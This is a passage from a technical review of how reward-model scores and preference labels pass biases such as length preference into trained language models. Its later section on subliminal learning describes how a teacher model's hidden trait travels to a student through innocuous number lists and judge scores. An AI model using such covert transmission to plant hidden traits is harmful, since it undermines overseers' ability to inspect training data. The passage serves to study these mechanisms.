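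Some methods also use soft labels to measure uncertainty. The method in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds protection against uncertain labels but treats a hard label as the truth. Rounding 0.55 to 1 would therefore remove that protection from the pairs where a small bias can decide the winner.

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so N alone sets the strength of optimization. In the earlier case, a reward model gives one point per unit of quality and half a point per unit of length, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 answers is then on average 1.58 units better and 0.79 units longer than a typical one. *InfAlign* (2024) also uses only the order. It replaces each score with its quantile among the reference model's answers, so the policy's win rate and its distance from the reference model no longer depend on which reward model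 supplied the scores. The direction in which the policy changes still depends on the reward model, which determines which answers rank highest.

GRPO is harder to classify because it both subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that subtracting the average reduces noise without changing the direction of the average update, as long as each answer's reward depends only on that answer. The division changes the size of the scores. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that with two answers per group, the result is always +1 for the better-scoring answer and −1 for the other, so developers who train this way on soft scores are in effect using rounded labels.

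In very large groups, the division turns each reward into a multiple of the standard deviation among the current policy's answers. Suppose half the answers are long and receive the 0.5 bonus. If quality has a standard deviation of 2, the bonus becomes 0.25 after the division. If quality's standard deviation is only 0.1, the bonus becomes 1.86, more than seven times as large. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the division keeps the sign of every relative score but gives more weight to groups with little spread. So the same length bias has the most influence on prompts where the answers are otherwise about equally good.

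GRPO also uses a nonstandard penalty for distance from the reference model, so its final policy does not follow the exponential formula. Vojnovic and Yun show that using the standard KL penalty and leaving out the division would restore that formula, so the policy would reflect the full size of the scores.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on a reward model's scores for groups of eight answers, with and without the division. Leaving out the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, from 57.0 to 61.2 percent, or from 48.7 to 52.6 percent after correcting for answer length. On mathematics problems, where the reward was simply whether the answer was correct, the division made little difference. Their explanation is that the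 division magnifies random errors in the scores when true quality hardly varies. It would magnify a consistent bias by the same factor, though they did not measure how much the reward model's biases affected the policy.

*AlphaBet* (2026) found a similar distortion in models that forecast events. The reward was a score that is highest, on average, when a forecaster reports honest probabilities. With the division, the forecasts became too extreme, though the models picked the most likely outcome about as accurately as before. Like rounding, the division preserved the order of the outcomes better than the size of the differences between them.

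One proposed remedy goes further by discarding the size of the scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained image generators and found that reward models gave similar images nearly identical scores. After the division, tiny differences drove the training. One reward model led to oversaturated colours and another to unnaturally dark pictures, while the scores kept rising. The researchers instead had a model compare every pair of images in a group, and used each image's share of wins as its reward. This greatly reduced the problem and improved the overall score on their benchmark by 5.84 percentage points.

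They credit the improvement partly to win rates being robust to small biases. Win rates are robust to small random errors, but not to a small consistent preference. Suppose four of eight equally good images are dark, and the comparison model always slightly prefers dark ones. Every dark image then beats every light one, and after the division the two groups' average rewards are about 1.7 standard deviations apart, however slight the preference was. The experiment also replaced a model that scores single images with one that compares pairs, so it changed the source of the signal as well as its form. The new model may have had less of the bias to begin with.

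### When people and the reward model value length differently

A reward model's bonus for length may differ from people's. Suppose people give longer answers a bonus of 0.2, so they choose the longer of two equally good answers 55 percent of the time. The table compares their votes with labels from reward models that have smaller, equal or larger bonuses. It again assumes that differences in quality have a standard deviation of 1. The last column shows how much training on the full bonus multiplies the odds of a longer, equally good answer at β = 0.1.

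| Source and its length bonus | Longer answer wins, soft or sampled | Longer answer wins, rounded | Change in odds at full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 0.2 | 54% | – | × 7.4 |
| Reward model, 0.05 | 51% | 52% | × 1.6 |
| Reward model, 0.1 | 52% | 54% | × 2.7 |
| Reward model, 0.2 | 54% | 58% | × 7.4 |
| Reward model, 0.5 | 60% | 69% | × 148 |

The reward model's soft scores pass on less length bias than people's hard labels if its bonus for length is smaller than people's, and more if it is larger. Both cases are realistic, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found reward models that favoured jargon far more than people did but favoured agreeable answers about as much as people did or slightly less.

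Rounding changes how large a reward model's length bonus must be for its labels to favor longer answers as often as people's votes do. With only half of people's bonus, a reward model produces rounded labels in which longer answers win 54 percent of the time, the same as in people's votes. A policy that can detect only length would learn the same bias from both, but one that can also detect quality would learn a smaller length bonus relative to quality from the reward model's labels, rounded or not.

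Win rates from different kinds of label are therefore hard to compare. When Fisch and colleagues relabelled a summarization dataset with a reward model, longer summaries won 61 percent of the time. If those labels were rounded to a winner and quality differences had a standard deviation of 1, the reward model's bonus for length would be about 0.28. If the same 61 percent came from individual human votes, the bonus would be a little over 0.5.

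The reward model must also learn people's bonus for longer answers from a limited number of votes. With 400 votes on equally good pairs, the standard error of 0.025 in the win rate corresponds to about 0.1 points of reward, so a reward model could easily learn a bonus of 0.3 instead of 0.2. A policy trained directly on the same votes would face the same random error. But once the reward model has learned 0.3, every score it gives includes the error, and scoring more pairs doesn't reduce it. At β = 0.1, the extra 0.1 points increases the multiplier on a longer answer's odds from about 7 to about 20.

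## Experiments that train on scores and on labels from the same preference data

These calculations simplify real training. A fair test trains two policies from the same preference data, one on the recorded winners and the other on the scores of a reward model trained on those winners. Fisch and colleagues ran this test with a length bias whose size they could set.

### Summaries with a planted length bias

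The data came from TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that people had compared. Fisch and colleagues trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it as an oracle, a stand-in for people's true preferences. They used the oracle to relabel every pair and later to grade the trained policies, so the training labels and the final grades came from the same model.

The researchers selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each from the relabelled data. The longer summary was preferred in 20 percent of the pairs in one set, 30 percent in the next, and so on up to 80 percent. They changed no labels, so every label still agreed with the oracle, and the planted bias came only from which pairs they chose.

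If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, selecting pairs in this way has the same effect as adding a constant to the longer summary's lead:

constant = log(odds after selection) − log(odds before selection)

Before selection, the longer summary won 61 percent of the time, or odds of 1.56 to 1. The odds are 4 to 1 in the 80 percent set, where the constant is +0.94, and 1 to 4 in the 20 percent set, where it is −1.83. The strongest planted penalty for length is therefore about twice the strongest planted bonus. Training can easily pick up such a constant because, as *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) points out, a policy can lower the DPO loss by using any feature that predicts the winner.

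All the policies started from PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model already trained on human-written summaries. For each of the seven sets, Fisch and colleagues trained policies with DPO, with IPO, and by distilling a reward model trained on the same 30,000 pairs. IPO is a useful control because it uses the same squared-error loss as distillation but gives every winner the same target, so the shape of the loss can't explain any advantage distillation has over IPO.

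Distillation beat both DPO and IPO in the sets where the longer summary won at most half the time. It also beat both in the 70 and 80 percent sets, where distilling a single reward model gave the best results of any method.

IPO's fixed target may be part of its trouble. Suppose summary C beats B and B beats A, and IPO's target for every win is 1 point. The policy can satisfy both labels by putting C 2 points above A. A third label recording that C beats A is further evidence for C, so it should widen C's lead over A. But its target is also 1 point, and the best compromise among the three labels shrinks the lead to 1.33. A reward model's scores avoid this conflict because the gap between C and A always equals the gap between C and B plus the gap between B and A.

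### The pessimistic ensemble

A reward model trained on a biased set may learn the wrong lesson about length, so Fisch and colleagues also tried training a policy on several reward models at once. From each training set they drew five smaller ones, in which the longer summary won 20, 40, 50, 60 or 80 percent of the time, and trained a reward model on each. The policy then had to do well by the standards of whichever reward model rated its progress lowest:

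maximize: lowest value, over the five reward models, of (policy's average reward − reference model's average reward) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

Suppose the five reward models reward accuracy equally, but give +0.8, +0.4, 0, −0.4 and −0.8 points for each unit of extra length. A policy loses points under the last model if it writes longer summaries and under the first if it writes shorter ones, so it does best by becoming more accurate without changing length.

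Fisch and colleagues prove that the solution is the policy closest to the reference model among those the individual reward models would produce. In practice, they approximated it with a loss that compared the policy, for each batch, with the reward model that already fitted it best. A second penalty kept the policy close to the reference model.

The ensemble generally gave the best results when the data favoured shorter summaries. Building it requires knowing the bias in advance, however, because the researchers varied length on purpose. An ensemble of snapshots from one reward model's training gave no benefit. Adding the second penalty to ordinary DPO, without a reward model, did not match distillation, so the penalty alone does not explain the gains.

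### Less noise or more length?

The oracle was trained on human judgments and, like people, favours longer summaries. A policy can therefore earn a higher grade by writing better summaries or just longer ones. When the data favoured long summaries, distillation may have done well because the reward model removed noise, or because it passed on a preference for length that the oracle also has.

The ensemble's results make the second explanation plausible. Fisch and colleagues tracked which of the five reward models the policy matched most closely. When the data favoured short summaries, it was mostly a model trained to favour long ones, and when the data favoured long summaries, it was mostly one trained to favour short ones. The ensemble pushed against the data's bias in both cases. This worked best when it pushed toward the oracle's preference for length, but the single reward model did better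 when the ensemble pushed against that preference.

The oracle's preferences can't explain why distilling a single reward model also beat DPO when the data favoured short summaries. That reward model was trained on the same pairs as DPO, and passing on their bias against length should have lowered the policy's grade. Either the distilled policy picked up less of this bias than the DPO policy did, or its summaries were better in other ways that made up for it. In both cases, training on the scores did no more damage overall than training on the labels.

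Knowing the lengths of the policies' summaries would help separate these explanations, but Fisch and colleagues report only the oracle's grades. Comparing grades among summaries of equal length, as Singhal and colleagues did for PPO, would help more.

The methods also differed in how strongly they optimized, because the researchers chose the best β separately for each method and training set. For the DPO-based methods, a larger β, which means weaker optimization, worked better when the data favoured short summaries and so conflicted with the oracle's preferences, as the third view predicts.

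The differences were small when the labels were ordinary human choices with no planted bias. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, a Gemini model picked the ensemble policy over the starting model in 65.8 percent of comparisons, against 65.6 percent for the policy distilled from one reward model and 64.2 percent for DPO. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble policy won 49.7 percent and lost 46.9 percent, while the single-model version tied, with 48.2 percent wins and 48.2 percent losses.

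### What a reward model can add without new data

A reward model can help even when it has seen only pairs that the policy could have learned from directly. This is surprising because processing the pairs cannot add information to them. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that a model learns preferences more easily as a score than as changes to the probabilities of whole texts.

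They tested this on HH-RLHF, using a "gold" reward model in place of human annotators so that they knew the true win probabilities. They trained a second reward model and a DPO policy from the same language model on the same labels. The second reward model's win probabilities were closer to the true ones than those implied by the DPO policy, and it judged newly generated answers more accurately.

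This helps to explain the success of iterative DPO, in which the policy writes several new answers, a reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains on that pair. This rounds the reward model's scores to a hard label. Zhang and colleagues' method uses only the original pairs and mixes each recorded label with the reward model's win probability. It performed about as well as iterative DPO with 42 percent less training time, and better than existing methods that use only the original pairs. So a reward model can help whether it supplies hard or soft labels. But in the controlled experiments the gold model also graded the answers, so if it was biased toward longer answers, it would have counted the extra length as quality.

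*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduces DRDO, a method that uses both scores and labels. It adds a small reward-predicting output to the policy and trains that output to match the gaps between a reward model's scores. A separate part of the loss uses the hard labels to make preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable. The scores therefore affect the policy's answers only indirectly, by shaping the internal features that reward prediction and answer generation share.

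GPT-4o preferred DRDO's summaries of news articles to DPO's in about 80 percent of comparisons, and to those from Fisch and colleagues' ensemble method in about 79 percent. The advantage was about the same whether the training pairs were clear or ambiguous. In a small test on 40 prompts, the full method beat a version without the scores 85 to 15 and a version without the labels 90 to 10. The last result is unsurprising because only the labels directly train the policy's choice of words. DRDO also has no penalty for moving away from the reference model, so its large lead over DPO can't be attributed to the scores alone.

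Nath and colleagues report that DRDO's smaller models had mixed results on UltraFeedback, where they wrote about 212 tokens on average, compared with 191 for their counterparts and 169 for the preferred answers in the data. The researchers suggest that a spurious link between length and reward may be responsible.

### One rater, two forms of label

Unlike these experiments, *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* took its soft and hard labels from the same source. The large language model PaLM 2-L gave a win probability for each pair of answers. The researchers trained some policies on those probabilities and others on the same probabilities rounded to 0 or 1.

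They used the soft labels in two ways. The simpler one, cDPO, uses each pair's own probability as the target in the DPO loss, whereas the version that Cho and colleagues tested softened every label equally. The paper's new method, GDPO, uses the probability p as a weight on the policy's implicit reward gap m:

GDPO loss = −log σ((2p − 1) × m)

A label of 0.5 has no effect, a label of 0.55 multiplies the gap by 0.1, and a label of 1 gives ordinary DPO. Unlike cDPO, GDPO sets no limit on the gap, because with any label above 0.5, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The table shows the percentage of each policy's answers that a judge preferred to reference answers written by PaLM 2-L.

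| Task | Rounded labels (DPO) | Soft labels as targets (cDPO) | Soft labels as weights (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
| Helpful answers | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Harmless answers | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Everyday plans | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| Everyday plans, confident labels removed | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 |

Soft labels helped when used as weights, but as targets they were usually worse than rounded labels. The gap was largest when most labels were uncertain, which is when soft labels should have helped most.

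The researchers trace this to the policies always choosing the most probable next token when writing answers. Suppose a policy can give only two answers and starts with a 40 percent chance of the better one. Training on a soft label of 0.55 aims for a reward gap of 0.2, which at β = 1 raises that chance to 45 percent. The policy has then learned the preference exactly but still gives the worse answer every time. If training keeps widening the gap, the policy eventually switches to the better answer.

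The soft targets did produce the most faithful copy of the rater. The researchers checked how often each policy's implicit reward agreed with PaLM 2-L about which of two plans was better. DPO agreed on 94 percent of pairs like those in training, but on only 62 percent of pairs that included a plan by GPT-4. Averaged over both kinds of pairs, cDPO agreed most often. Copying a rater's preferences accurately is therefore not the same as writing answers that the rater likes.

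The two soft methods should limit a small length bias equally well at first. If a length bonus raises the label for two equally good answers from 0.50 to 0.55, both methods start with a tenth of the gradient that a rounded label gives. GDPO then keeps slowly widening the gap between the two answers, while cDPO stops at 0.2. The experiment does not show how this affected the length of the models' answers. PaLM 2-L supplied the labels, wrote many of the answers and judged the outputs, so any bias it had would have looked like quality in the evaluation.

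In a further test, each policy labelled its own new answers during training. GDPO gained most, and DPO did worse because rounding turned the policy's uncertain preferences into definite ones.

### A direct look at length

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) examined length bias in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*. They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters using four methods, each in more than 200 settings. DPO and a variant called SimPO used the reward model's scores only to label a winner and a loser in each pair of answers. REBEL fitted the gaps between scores by squared error, the loss that Fisch and colleagues used for distillation. QRPO replaced each score with its quantile among the scores of the reference model's answers, as *InfAlign* does.

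The policies trained on winners had a strong length bias, unlike those trained on scores or quantiles. SimPO corrects for length in its loss and produced shorter answers overall, but its policies were still strongly biased. These results are the opposite of what the second view implies, and they fit the calculation that rounding enlarges a small bias when answers are close in quality.

QRPO's result suggests that a signal can be graded without keeping the original size of the scores. Quantiles of the reference model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the constant Z in the formula for the optimal policy has an exact value:

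Z = β × (exp(1/β) − 1)

QRPO can therefore set a target for each answer separately. At β = 0.1, the best answer should become 10 times as probable as before, an answer at the 77th percentile should keep its probability, and a median answer should fall to about a fifteenth of its probability. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a median answer gets an undeserved 0.5 points for length, it rises to the 69th percentile and its target probability is about seven times as high as it should be. The bias still passes through, but its effect depends on how far it moves the answer up the ranking.

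Matrenok and colleagues limit their conclusion to robust reward models. Scores from a model that strongly overrated length would pass that error on. Training on scores also didn't always give better overall performance. On LeetCode programming problems, where the score was the share of tests passed, the two methods that train on scores, QRPO and REBEL, reached 32.7 and 26.1 percent, while DPO, which trains on preference labels, reached 30.2 percent.

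DPO may also add some length bias of its own. Lamparth and colleagues, citing work by Park and colleagues, report that DPO's implicit reward correlates only weakly with length on answers like those in the training data, but substantially on answers the trained policy writes. Some of the difference between DPO and REBEL could therefore come from the loss function. To isolate the effect of rounding, researchers would have to train one DPO model on the rounded winners and another on the win probabilities from the same scores, then compare the lengths of the models' answers.

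### Soft labels for the reward model

The form of the label also matters one step earlier, when the reward model is trained. Anthropic made an early comparison in 2022 while training an assistant to be harmless. A language model, instead of people, judged which of two answers was less harmful, and its probabilities for the two answers became the reward model's training labels. These soft labels gave much better results than labels rounded to 0 or 1, probably because the probabilities were well calibrated.

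When the judge reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, because it had usually settled on one answer by then. Anthropic clamped these probabilities before using them as labels. Limiting them to between 20 and 80 percent helped slightly, and limiting them to between 40 and 60 percent helped more. Without clamping, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

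Clamped labels are called soft, but they add no information about individual pairs. If every label starts near 0 or 1, clamping turns nearly all of them into 0.4 or 0.6. A label of 0.8 corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39 points and a label of 0.6 to a gap of 0.41, so the narrower range shrinks the rewards to less than a third. The policy then learns much as it would with a larger β, so the improvement is better evidence for the third view than for the first. Even with clamping, assistants trained for too long began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts.

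In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied soft labels on human choices. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the score gap between the two answers in each pair. In about a quarter of the pairs, the answer people had rejected scored higher on average. In one such pair, the answer recorded as preferred was "That's a tough one" and the rejected answer was a paragraph of advice on how to study.

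GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6 percent of the 500 validation pairs where the reward models most strongly favoured the recorded winner, but on only 16.4 percent of the 500 where they most strongly favoured the loser. The researchers then trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. The two tenths with the lowest average preference for the recorded winner produced models that did worse than chance, but the same pairs became useful for training when their labels were reversed.

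The tenth of pairs with the clearest winners was not the best training data either. In one such pair, a user asks for a singer's home address, and one answer refuses while the other complies. When the reward model trained on pairs like this, its loss quickly fell to zero and it learned surface patterns. Softening all the labels by the same amount kept the loss from reaching zero and significantly improved the model's accuracy on other pairs. A reward model can therefore learn a shortcut from hard labels even when every label is correct, and the soft scores later used to train a policy may reflect that shortcut.

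Reward models trained with reversed or softened labels also made PPO more stable, and GPT-4 rated the resulting policies clearly more harmless but only slightly more helpful. However, when labels are corrected by a vote of ten reward models that all overrate long answers, the vote will also override people who rightly preferred a short one.

### Changing only the source

Policies trained on the same answers can learn different biases if their hard labels come from different sources. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared DPO on winners chosen by GPT-4o with DPO on pairs where the larger model's answer always wins. The policy trained on GPT-4o's choices wrote answers about 200 characters longer. The likely cause, according to the paper, is that GPT-4o prefers longer answers. The comparison didn't include a policy trained on soft scores.

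Training on hard human labels also makes answers longer. *BA-DPO* (2026) trained policies on MultiPref's human annotations, and ordinary DPO lengthened their answers. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the judge's ratings rose with average length, so we can't tell from the ratings alone whether a policy improved or only became wordier. The ratings were 4.9 for the reference model, 6.5 for DPO and 6.7 for a method whose answers were longer still.

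### The comparison that is missing

The table sorts the main experiments by whether they changed the source of the training signal, its form or both.

| Experiment | Signals compared | What changed | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisch and colleagues, summaries | Oracle's winners; scores of a reward model trained on them | Source and form | Oracle's reward |
| Fisch and colleagues, helpfulness | People's choices; scores of a reward model trained on them | Source and form | Judge's preference |
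| Zhang and colleagues | Gold model's labels; those labels mixed with a reward model's probabilities | Source and form | Gold reward and benchmarks |
| Nath and colleagues | Recorded winners; winners plus a reward model's scores | Source, form and loss | Judge's preference |
| *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* | One rater's probabilities, rounded or exact | Form | Same rater's preference |
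| Matrenok and colleagues | One reward model's winners; its scores | Form and loss | Quality and length bias |
| Anthropic, 2022 | One judge's probabilities, rounded or exact | Form, in reward-model training | Quality |
| Wang and colleagues | People's choices, hard or softened | Form, in reward-model training | Accuracy |
| *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* | GPT-4o's winners; the larger model's answers | Source | Quality and length |

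None of these experiments compared training on people's choices with training on a reward model's scores and also measured how much of a known bias reached the policy. Fisch and colleagues came closest, but their experiment on bias used labels from an oracle, and their experiment with people's choices measured only which answers a judge preferred. None of the experiments tested whether sycophancy was passed on, and none trained policies on sampled labels alongside exact ones, as Liu and colleagues did for reward models.

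The missing experiment would train a reward model on pairs labelled with individual human votes. It would then train four policies on the same pairs with the same DPO loss, each using a different kind of label: the human votes, labels sampled from the reward model's probabilities, the exact probabilities, or the probabilities rounded to 0 or 1. The researchers would adjust β until all four policies had moved equally far from the reference model. They would measure how much people, the reward model and each policy favour length and agreement, using answers that differ in only one of these features. Comparing the policies trained on human votes and on sampled labels would show the effect of the source, because both kinds of label are hard and equally noisy. Comparing sampled with exact labels would show the effect of noise, and comparing exact with rounded labels would show the effect of rounding.

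## Whether hidden traits need soft scores to travel

If soft scores pass on more bias because they hold more information, the difference should be largest for a trait that readers can't see in the text. Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait, is therefore a better test than length or agreement, which anyone can see in an answer.

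### A preference hidden in numbers

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a student, a copy of the original model without the instruction, on the rest. The student developed the same preference. Code and written-out reasoning also transmitted traits.

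The student trained only on the numbers the teacher produced, not on the probabilities behind them, so it learned the trait from hard labels. But a list of ten three-digit numbers can carry almost 100 bits, while a preference label, which records only which answer won, carries one.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Under suitable conditions, according to the summary by Tang, Anand and Paulo in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), training on any of the teacher's outputs then moves the student in the teacher's direction. A linear approximation shows why. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let g be the gradient of some output, which describes how that output responds to each weight. The trait shifts the teacher's output by g·Δ. A student that starts from the original weights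 and reduces its squared error on this output changes its weights by a small multiple of (g·Δ)g. Measured along Δ, that step is proportional to

(g·Δ)²

Because (g·Δ)² cannot be negative, each example moves the student toward the teacher or leaves the distance along Δ unchanged, even if the example is only a list of numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different gradient, h, so the square becomes (g·Δ)(h·Δ). This product can be negative, so steps from different examples can cancel.

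This argument fits a teacher that acquired its trait through training. For a teacher that was only given an instruction, Blank and colleagues found that the instruction acts much like a steering vector, which is a fixed vector added to the network's internal activations. Students trained on the numbers the teacher generated learned a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher as it generated those numbers, students picked up almost none of the trait. The trait also failed to transfer for four animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) whose vectors could not change the model's answers directly. A trait that amounts to a single direction needs little information from each example, because thousands of examples can each shift the student slightly in that direction.

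The link between an animal and particular numbers seems largely accidental. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and the student. If the link came from learned associations, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened transfer. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times in a Llama model. A student that shares the teacher's accidental connections can recover the animal from the numbers, but an unrelated student usually can't.

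### What sampled text contains, and what students learn from it

Sampled text can in principle identify a hidden instruction exactly. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, consider what happens if someone gives the original model a candidate instruction s and measures how well it predicts the teacher's text:

average loss with s = constant + KL(teacher's outputs ‖ outputs with s)

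The KL term is zero only when the two output distributions are identical. With unlimited samples, and under mild conditions, the true instruction fits better than any other. For a similar reason, sampled preference labels lead to the same policy as exact probabilities, given enough data.

Hu and colleagues then searched for such instructions, using 10,000 number lists for each of four animals. In 18 of 20 attempts, their method found an instruction that named the right animal. It also recovered the trait from some datasets that had not changed a student's preferences, so a student's failure to pick up a trait does not prove that the hard labels lack it.

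Whether the student picks up the trait depends on several details of training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Transfer was strongest when the addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when the prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9 percent when the prompt was empty, compared with 8.9 percent for the untrained model. Tang and colleagues found transfer after training all the weights of a small model with a simpler optimizer, so LoRA is not necessary.

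Nief and colleagues also varied how randomly the teacher chose its numbers. A preference for cats was transmitted best when the teacher always took the most likely token, which is the equivalent of rounding, but more random sampling worked better for eagles. They suggest the best setting depends on how confident the teacher is at the few positions where the trait changes its prediction.

Suppose there are two possible digits, and a trait raises the probability of one from 48 to 53 percent. Rounding to the more likely digit changes the output every time, while sampling produces that digit only five percentage points more often. If the trait instead raises the probability from 20 to 25 percent, rounding hides the shift and sampling still reveals it. Rounding a reward model's scores can enlarge or erase a length bonus in the same way.

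### Sampled numbers and full probabilities

Tang and colleagues studied hard and soft labels in the same project, mainly using a small, 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open language models. In the hard-label experiments, students trained on 10,000 lists of numbers sampled from a biased teacher. In the soft-label experiments, the student wrote continuations of ordinary text, then learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token at every position. The researchers screened the text for animals and related words.

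Soft labels gave more consistent transfer with less training. After about 5,000 samples, every soft-label student gave the target animal a higher probability than its control, which had learned from a teacher without the preference. The median increase was 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the animal. One pass through the hard-label data covered 10,000 lists, and the results varied widely with the settings used to train the teacher.

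This looks like strong evidence for the second view, but the experiments differed in more than the form of the label.

| | Sampled numbers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| How the teacher learned its preference | 50 short statements | About 8,000 documents |
| Who wrote the student's training text | The teacher | The student |
| Kind of text | Lists of numbers | Ordinary prose |
| What the student learned at each position | One chosen token | Probabilities for about 50,000 tokens |
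| Teacher's probability for the animal's name | Not shown | Shown |

Some of these differences turned out to matter less in further tests. A teacher trained on the short statements also passed on its preference through probabilities, as did teachers that scored existing text instead of the student's own. But Tang and colleagues did not train students on sampled tokens and exact probabilities from the same teacher at the same positions in the same text.

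The animal's name matters most for the comparison because a teacher that favours bears gives the word "bear" extra probability in many places where the text doesn't mention bears. A student that matches the full distribution learns this directly, however carefully the researchers filter the text. To test how much this contributed, Tang and colleagues trained students on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, then repeated the training with 43 animal-name tokens removed from the loss. Removing these tokens sharply reduced transfer. Some remained when teacher and student came from the same model, but almost none when a 160-million-parameter teacher trained a 410-million-parameter student.

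Much of the advantage of soft labels here therefore came from probabilities that directly reveal the preference. A reward model gives only one number for a whole answer, with no separate value for "bear".

Students picked up the preference most strongly when they learned from the 5 to 30 most likely tokens, rather than from all 50,304. Learning from only the most likely token came closest to using a rounded label, but it damaged general language ability so badly that the researchers excluded those students.

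### How little of the hard labels is enough

The hard-label experiments also show how simple a hidden signal can be. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's lists. They then took lists from the original, unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies, so the new lists contained no information about the order of the teacher's numbers or how those numbers depended on the prompt.

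Across four animals and three versions of Pythia, these artificial lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer. In one case, the student gave "dog" a probability of 73 percent after training on the teacher's own lists, 46 percent after the artificial ones and 1 percent after the unbiased model's lists. Transfer also depended on which numbers were frequent. When the researchers assigned the same set of frequencies to different numbers of the same length, transfer fell to nearly the control level in five of six tests.

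The percentages partly reflect list length. These teachers usually stopped after about one number, while the artificial lists had about ten, which gave the student more draws from the same frequencies. With one number per list, the artificial data kept 29 percent of the transfer for dogs in the fully trained Pythia model. In OLMo, another family of open models, even the longer lists kept only 5 to 36 percent. In earlier work on larger models, shuffling the teacher's numbers across lists removed most of the effect, so simple frequencies may matter less in the models people use.

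Hard labels are good at conveying a shift in how often certain numbers appear, which is visible across 10,000 lists but not in any single one. A preference for longer answers likewise shows up as a shift in how often the longer answer wins.

Teachers that express a preference equally strongly can pass on different amounts of it. In the soft-label experiments, some teachers learned to favour bears from documents that mentioned the animal's popularity near the beginning, and others from documents that mentioned it near the end. Both groups favoured bears about equally, but students of the first group inherited far less of the preference. If reward models behave similarly, measuring a reward model's bias on test pairs may not be enough to predict the policy's bias.

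### How closely teacher and student must be related

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and student need to share starting weights. For students trained on sampled numbers, the table shows the share of training runs in which the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase, percentage points |
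|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Cloud and colleagues' earlier results suggested that transfer might require shared starting weights. These results show that it doesn't, although transfer is much weaker without them. For Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

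With full token probabilities, the preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students of related teachers had no consistent advantage. The difference makes sense if much of the soft-label signal comes from the animal's name, because the token "bear" means the same thing in both models, while the link between bears and a particular number may exist in only one.

### A judge that only gives scores

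In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the teacher either wrote text or gave probabilities for tokens. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to training on a reward model. Their student wrote lists of invented words or decimal numbers, and a judge model gave each list a single score, the log-probability it assigned to that list. The judge was the student's own base model, given a preference for one animal through either an instruction or extra training.

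The student learned through GRPO, which rescales scores within each group of answers. Each group had eight answers. For every run, Kim and Choi trained a second student from the same starting point with a judge that favoured a different animal. Both students changed for many reasons unrelated to animals, such as learning the required format, so Kim and Choi could measure the hidden trait only by comparing the two.

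The researchers ran this test on all 48 combinations of two student models, two ways of biasing the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Two combinations failed an initial check because the student produced too few valid lists. The trait reached the student in 17 of the others, always in the judge's direction, with the expected share of false discoveries limited to 5 percent. Six of the 17 used lists of numbers, which could not contain any letters of an animal's name. In the remaining 29, the researchers could not confirm an effect or rule one out.

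The effect was small, typically changing the relative odds of the two animals' names by a factor of about 1.07. If one student gave the two names equal probability, the other would give the judge's animal a probability of 51.7 percent. In the strongest cell, the factor was about 1.18. The animals that students named in sampled answers changed in only two cells, which could be chance given twelve such tests. For comparison, the policy that Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT more than doubled the length of its answers.

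### Four stages between the judge and the answer

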